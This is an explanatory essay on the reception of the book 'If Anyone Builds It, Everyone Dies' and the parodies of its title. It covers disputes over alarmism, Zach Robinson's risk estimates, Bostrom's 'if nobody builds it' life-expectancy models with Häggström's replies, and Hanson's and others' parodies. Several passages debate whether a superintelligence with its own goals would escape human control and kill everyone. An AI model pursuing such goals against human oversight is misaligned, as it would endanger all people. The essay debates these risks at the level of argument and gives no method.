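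The complaint about alarmism concerns how the field looks to outsiders. Albergotti thought Yudkowsky and Soares left "no room for nuance or compromise". Stephen Marche, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, compared reading it to being with "the most annoying students you met in college" as they tried magic mushrooms. Yudkowsky defended himself by telling Albergotti that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". In *The title is reasonable*, Raymond Arnold argued that a striking claim starts a conversation in which other people can put forward weaker claims.

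Some evidence favours plain speaking. Wennerberg complains that AI safety researchers bury the risk of extinction under "dry qualifiers", or mention it as casually as a fun fact. But when he asked at a talk by Marx why campaigners against extinction and opponents of data centres had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. The Stop AI posters are very clear, yet he finds that few people outside a small community take the warning seriously.

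Allies of the AI industry have used the alarm politically. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, but that does not establish a motive, let alone show that the title supplied one. Mowshowitz expects opponents to use the field's most extreme view to discredit the whole field, and thinks they would find or invent such a view if the book did not exist.

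### The dispute over Zach Robinson

Zach Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement trying to do the most good it can. He also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. When the book came out, he thanked Yudkowsky and Soares on Twitter for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, but said they were "wrong about doom being inevitable". He cited 2022 estimates by AI researchers and by forecasters with strong records, which put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% to 3%. He argued that treating extinction as certain means giving AI's possible benefits no weight, and that it distracts from dangers such as mass surveillance and authoritarian power grabs.

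Readers on LessWrong objected that the book repeatedly says the opposite, and one pointed out that "the conditional is in the title!" One suspected that Robinson had not read it. Others were more forgiving. The book does treat doom as nearly inevitable once somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and one reader said that someone who rejected that claim might write something similar to Robinson's thread.

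Robinson did misstate the book by leaving out the "if". His figures do not settle the matter either, because an estimate for the period to 2100 includes the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, while the title is about what happens if somebody does.

Robinson also wrote that most people would not accept a 3% risk, or even a 0.3% risk, of losing those they love. His critics did not understand why someone with that view would not want a delay, since AI's benefits could come later and more safely. One critic quoted a joke in which the "nuanced, moderate take" is that superintelligence is moderately likely to cause extinction and nobody should try to delay it.

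Another commenter replied that delay has dangers too, because controlling AI chips everywhere would require draconian powers over people and industry, which might make a permanent dictatorship more likely. This commenter also doubted that the United States and China would risk war to enforce a ban unless they were nearly as certain of doom as Yudkowsky. If so, the treaty would need the confidence that moderates dislike in the title, and belief in a 10% risk would not be enough to sustain it.

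### Evidence on persuasion

Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment that compares the title with a milder sentence. The nearest thing is MIRI's focus groups for the book, but Soares gave no figures for them. In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read either the title or "If anyone builds it, we lose control", then ask both groups how worried they were and whether they would support a treaty.

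Research on public concern about AI suggests that the title starts at a disadvantage. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported this, gave no sample size or question wording. It also reported that a video by Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, did badly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title. The video then drew 10 million views. This suggests that a frightening word can attract an audience, but it was a single video without a control, and view counts don't measure whether viewers changed their minds.

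The book's sales and ratings are also weak evidence that its title persuades people. The book reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in Britain, and Amazon customers gave it 4.8 out of 5, but many of these buyers may already have agreed with the title. Hearing the argument at length does not always convince people either. The YouTube presenter Hank Green interviewed one of the book's authors on his channel and told the *Inquirer* that he still leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

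## Variations and parodies of the title

Writers who rework the title usually keep the frame "If [someone] builds it, [someone] [suffers or gains something]", which makes it a snowclone. The two clauses are short and parallel, each with a subject ending in "-one" and a plain present-tense verb. The contrast between "anyone" and "everyone" expresses the warning that one builder is enough to affect all of humanity. Since the title doesn't define "it", a writer can use the same word for a different technology.

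Some variants replace "anyone" with "someone", as in "If someone builds it, everyone dies". This is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, which differs only in being more emphatic.

Variations on the title do not seem to be very common. Only a handful have a traceable source and date. Most of these are headlines, and nearly all come from people writing about the book. Obvious replies ending in "everyone lives" or "everyone thrives" do not seem to have caught on, and neither do uses outside AI. The phrase "if you build it" is not evidence of the book's influence, because it was already famous from the 1989 film *Field of Dreams*, in which a voice tells a farmer, "If you build it, he will come."

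### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

The best-known variation that changes who builds it comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spent much of his career warning about extinction. After citing Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, he writes, "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He adds that most people are already dead and the rest will follow within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that shared human goals might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misplaced.

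Bostrom's sentence and the title would both be true if everyone died whether or not superintelligence were built. But "everyone dies" means something different in each. The title means that all humans die at about the same time and humanity ends, while Bostrom means that the people now alive die one by one, mostly of old age, and their descendants carry on. So the inversion supports building superintelligence only if the lives of existing people count for far more than the survival of humanity. Bostrom adopts that "person-affecting" view for the paper and leaves future generations for later work.

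His simplest model has two options: launch a superintelligence now or never launch one. Without it, he gives people an average of 40 more years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes that everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as

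x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Launching therefore raises average life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above about 97%. The figure of 40 years is rough, but using 50 would lower the answer only to 96%. The gap between the two lifespans matters much more, as the same formula shows with other inputs:

| Assumption | Years left without superintelligence | Years left after success | Break-even risk |
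|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simplest case | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Ordinary medicine gives people 200 years | 200 | 1,400 | 86% |
| Ordinary medicine gives people 700 years | 700 | 1,400 | 50% |

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. By his formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years and launch with a 32% risk of killing everyone, which gives an average of 774 years of life. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 4%, but most people now alive would have died by then, and the average would be only about 414 years.

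Some of his models also account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives by valuing each extra year less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The adjustment he takes from health economics is small. In a rough calculation for the simplest case, it lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%.

In many of the more complex models, the best plan is to move quickly until a superintelligence is ready to launch, then pause for months or a few years, because researchers would learn most once they had the real system to study. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

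### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the inversion "striking" and the paper's attitude reckless. He names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his views about AI, and was shocked to see him consider only people alive today. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, for example, and the calculation leaves that preference out. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and refuse even 1%. He has no survey to back this up, but his guess is so far below 97% that it could be quite inaccurate and still matter.

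Häggström also objects that a heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everybody. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that the builders should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss this. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because it treats billions of people who disagree as if they were one patient.

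Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to deflect objections to his conclusions, by answering that they are only what follows from the person-affecting view. Bostrom did tell LessWrong readers that he would not argue that this view is correct, only that it may be part of a better one. His subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, also states the restriction. But the inversion is much easier to remember than the subtitle, and one reader expected people to quote the surgery comparison without its caveats. Shlegeris has a similar objection to the book, whose title also leaves out the conditions.

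Other readers asked why the choice should be between superintelligence and death at the usual age. If ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" would no longer be true over the next few decades, and far fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off a launch for 50 years. In his model, a sudden fall in the death rate before launch lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically unless people give the distant future a lot of weight.

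One critic replied that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but he gave no numbers. The omission matters most for young people, who have the best chance of living to see new treatments.

The harshest reply starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also represent the share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, would then give an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than 40, so the killing would be worthwhile under the simplest model, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous. The reader thought a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse, because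 survivors of the massacre could at least have children and carry on.

Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. He added that the massacre would leave people with very unequal lives, which some would count against it. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers, such as the launch at 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is reasonable, but it comes from outside the models. To reject the massacre, people need moral considerations that the calculation leaves out, and those considerations may lead them to reject the gamble too.

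### The April Fools' version

A parody titled *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum for April Fools' Day 2026. The narrator sees an advertisement for the original book, is amazed that "the existence of mortality" was in dispute, and announces a book with the parody's title. The narrator complains that Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that people die in worlds with superintelligence.

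The post then gives a mock proof that death is real. If it were not, effective altruists would be immortal and multiply without limit. The narrator throws a quarter into a wishing well and wishes that they must all spend 1/p years talking about things they like without adding caveats, where p is the probability that a wish works for a penny. A quarter has a 25p chance of working, so the expected length is 25p × 1/p = 25 years, however small p is. Effective altruists would find this so painful that one of them would eventually build a time machine and stop the post from appearing. Because the post did appear, the narrator concludes that death must be real.

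Effective altruists are the main target. The wishing well mocks arguments in which a large enough payoff cancels out any improbability, and the narrator claims to be qualified to solve any problem because of "good epistemics" (sound habits of reasoning) that nobody has ever tested. The book and its admirers are a lesser target. When asked whether technology might stop ageing, the narrator is 100% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, because the book's authors "said so".

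The post does not mention Bostrom. Its joke depends on treating death as too obvious to discuss, whereas he argues from the premise that somebody might solve it.

### Changing the outcome

LessWrong readers had seriously proposed milder endings, such as "we lose control" and "everyone loses". In his review, Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, jokingly imagined a rebuttal with a title he guessed editors would like less. It began "If Anyone Builds It, Low Odds Anyone Dies" and continued with a prediction that the world would probably face "A Range of Serious Challenges That Merit Serious Global Cooperation".

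The joke is partly at his own expense, since an accurate summary of a moderate view makes a terrible title. But this title overstates his optimism. "Low odds anyone dies" means that a superintelligence would probably kill no one, while he argues in his review only that it probably would not kill or disempower everybody.

Christopher Moonlight's *If You Build It, Their Monopoly Dies* (2026), written for the film site Film Threat, changes both the builder and the victim in the book's title. Moonlight compares the original title to the tagline of a summer blockbuster and argues that its real purpose is to keep a powerful technology away from ordinary people. In his version, "you" means an independent creator, a small-business owner or a parent who wants more control over a child's education, and "their" refers to Yudkowsky and his wealthy backers. He likens them to Plato's philosopher kings,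 who tell the public a "noble lie" to keep it obedient.

Moonlight's version works only because he changes the meaning of "it". He is writing about AI that individuals can use, while the book is about superintelligence, which a few very large companies are trying to build. The treaty MIRI's researchers drafted is not aimed at people using AI to make a film. Moonlight has a stronger point about concentrated power, since the treaty's drafters accept that enforcing it could lead to authoritarian rule.

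The economist Robin Hanson (2025) parodied the title in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, which replaces building AI with change of any kind. As Hanson reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a mind will want once it has left the conditions that shaped it, and that a powerful mind with unpredictable wants will kill weaker ones. Hanson answers that this would apply to any descendants who differ from people today, including human ones, because culture changes what people want and future generations will be much more numerous and powerful. He concludes that the argument proves too much, since it would require people to prevent all such change.

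Some people told Hanson that AI differs because it will change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He doubts both, since culture also changes quickly and makes people "quite pliable". A commenter on his post gave a better answer, comparing values to the design of a car engine. Most arrangements of iron are not engines, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin the engine, but an engineer who understands the design can change it safely. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately raise or create others who value it.

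This explains how change could be safe when somebody guides it well. It is a weaker explanation of how undirected cultural drift could be safe, and the comparison suggests that such drift would be dangerous too. Hanson could take that as agreement that the book's argument applies beyond AI. He does not think the danger is real in either case, because he expects joy to be common among possible minds and expects training to give some evidence of what a mind will want later.

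### Questions and answers

Some headlines keep the title's idea but change the kind of sentence. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) is a critical review published in the magazine Mindplex a week after the book came out. Its title drops the "if", making it both a forecast that superintelligence will exist and a promise that it will be safe.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* turns the title into a question, and the reviewer comes close to answering yes. The reviewer agrees that people could not contain a superintelligence that pursued long-term goals of its own and had no particular wish to keep them alive, but mostly doubts whether "it" will be like that. A company might instead build something superhuman at honestly answering questions, with no goals beyond that, and the reviewer complains that the book hardly argues against this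 possibility. The reviewer accepts "the book's ominous title" but guesses that nobody will manage to build the thing it warns about, because current projects will produce systems that are superintelligent only in some respects.

After finishing the book, the same reviewer was unsure whether people could shape what an AI wants. So the "yes" applies to a superintelligence that does not care about people, and the reviewer leaves open whether every superintelligence would be like that. The reviewer still ends by opposing the companies' plans, arguing that no democratic society should let them take such a gamble.

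80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, changed one of its headings from a statement to a question. In *New Video* (2026), Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd announced a film about the book for the organisation's YouTube channel on 10 March 2026, with the book's full title in the heading. In a copy from the following day, 80,000 Hours' own article about the film has the heading "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". By September the heading was *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, although the web address still had the old wording and the text was the same. A companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, keeps "anyone", as does the list of films in 80,000 Hours' *Our videos*. The companion page gives the film's title as "The AI book that's freaking out national security advisors", which doesn't use the slogan.

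80,000 Hours does not explain the new heading in the article. The old one could be read as either the book's title or the organisation's own opinion, and a question avoids that confusion. A question also suits the film because Floyd's interviewees reacted to the book's claims in very different ways. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, but also a congressman, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Floyd found the book compelling and was more worried after reading it.
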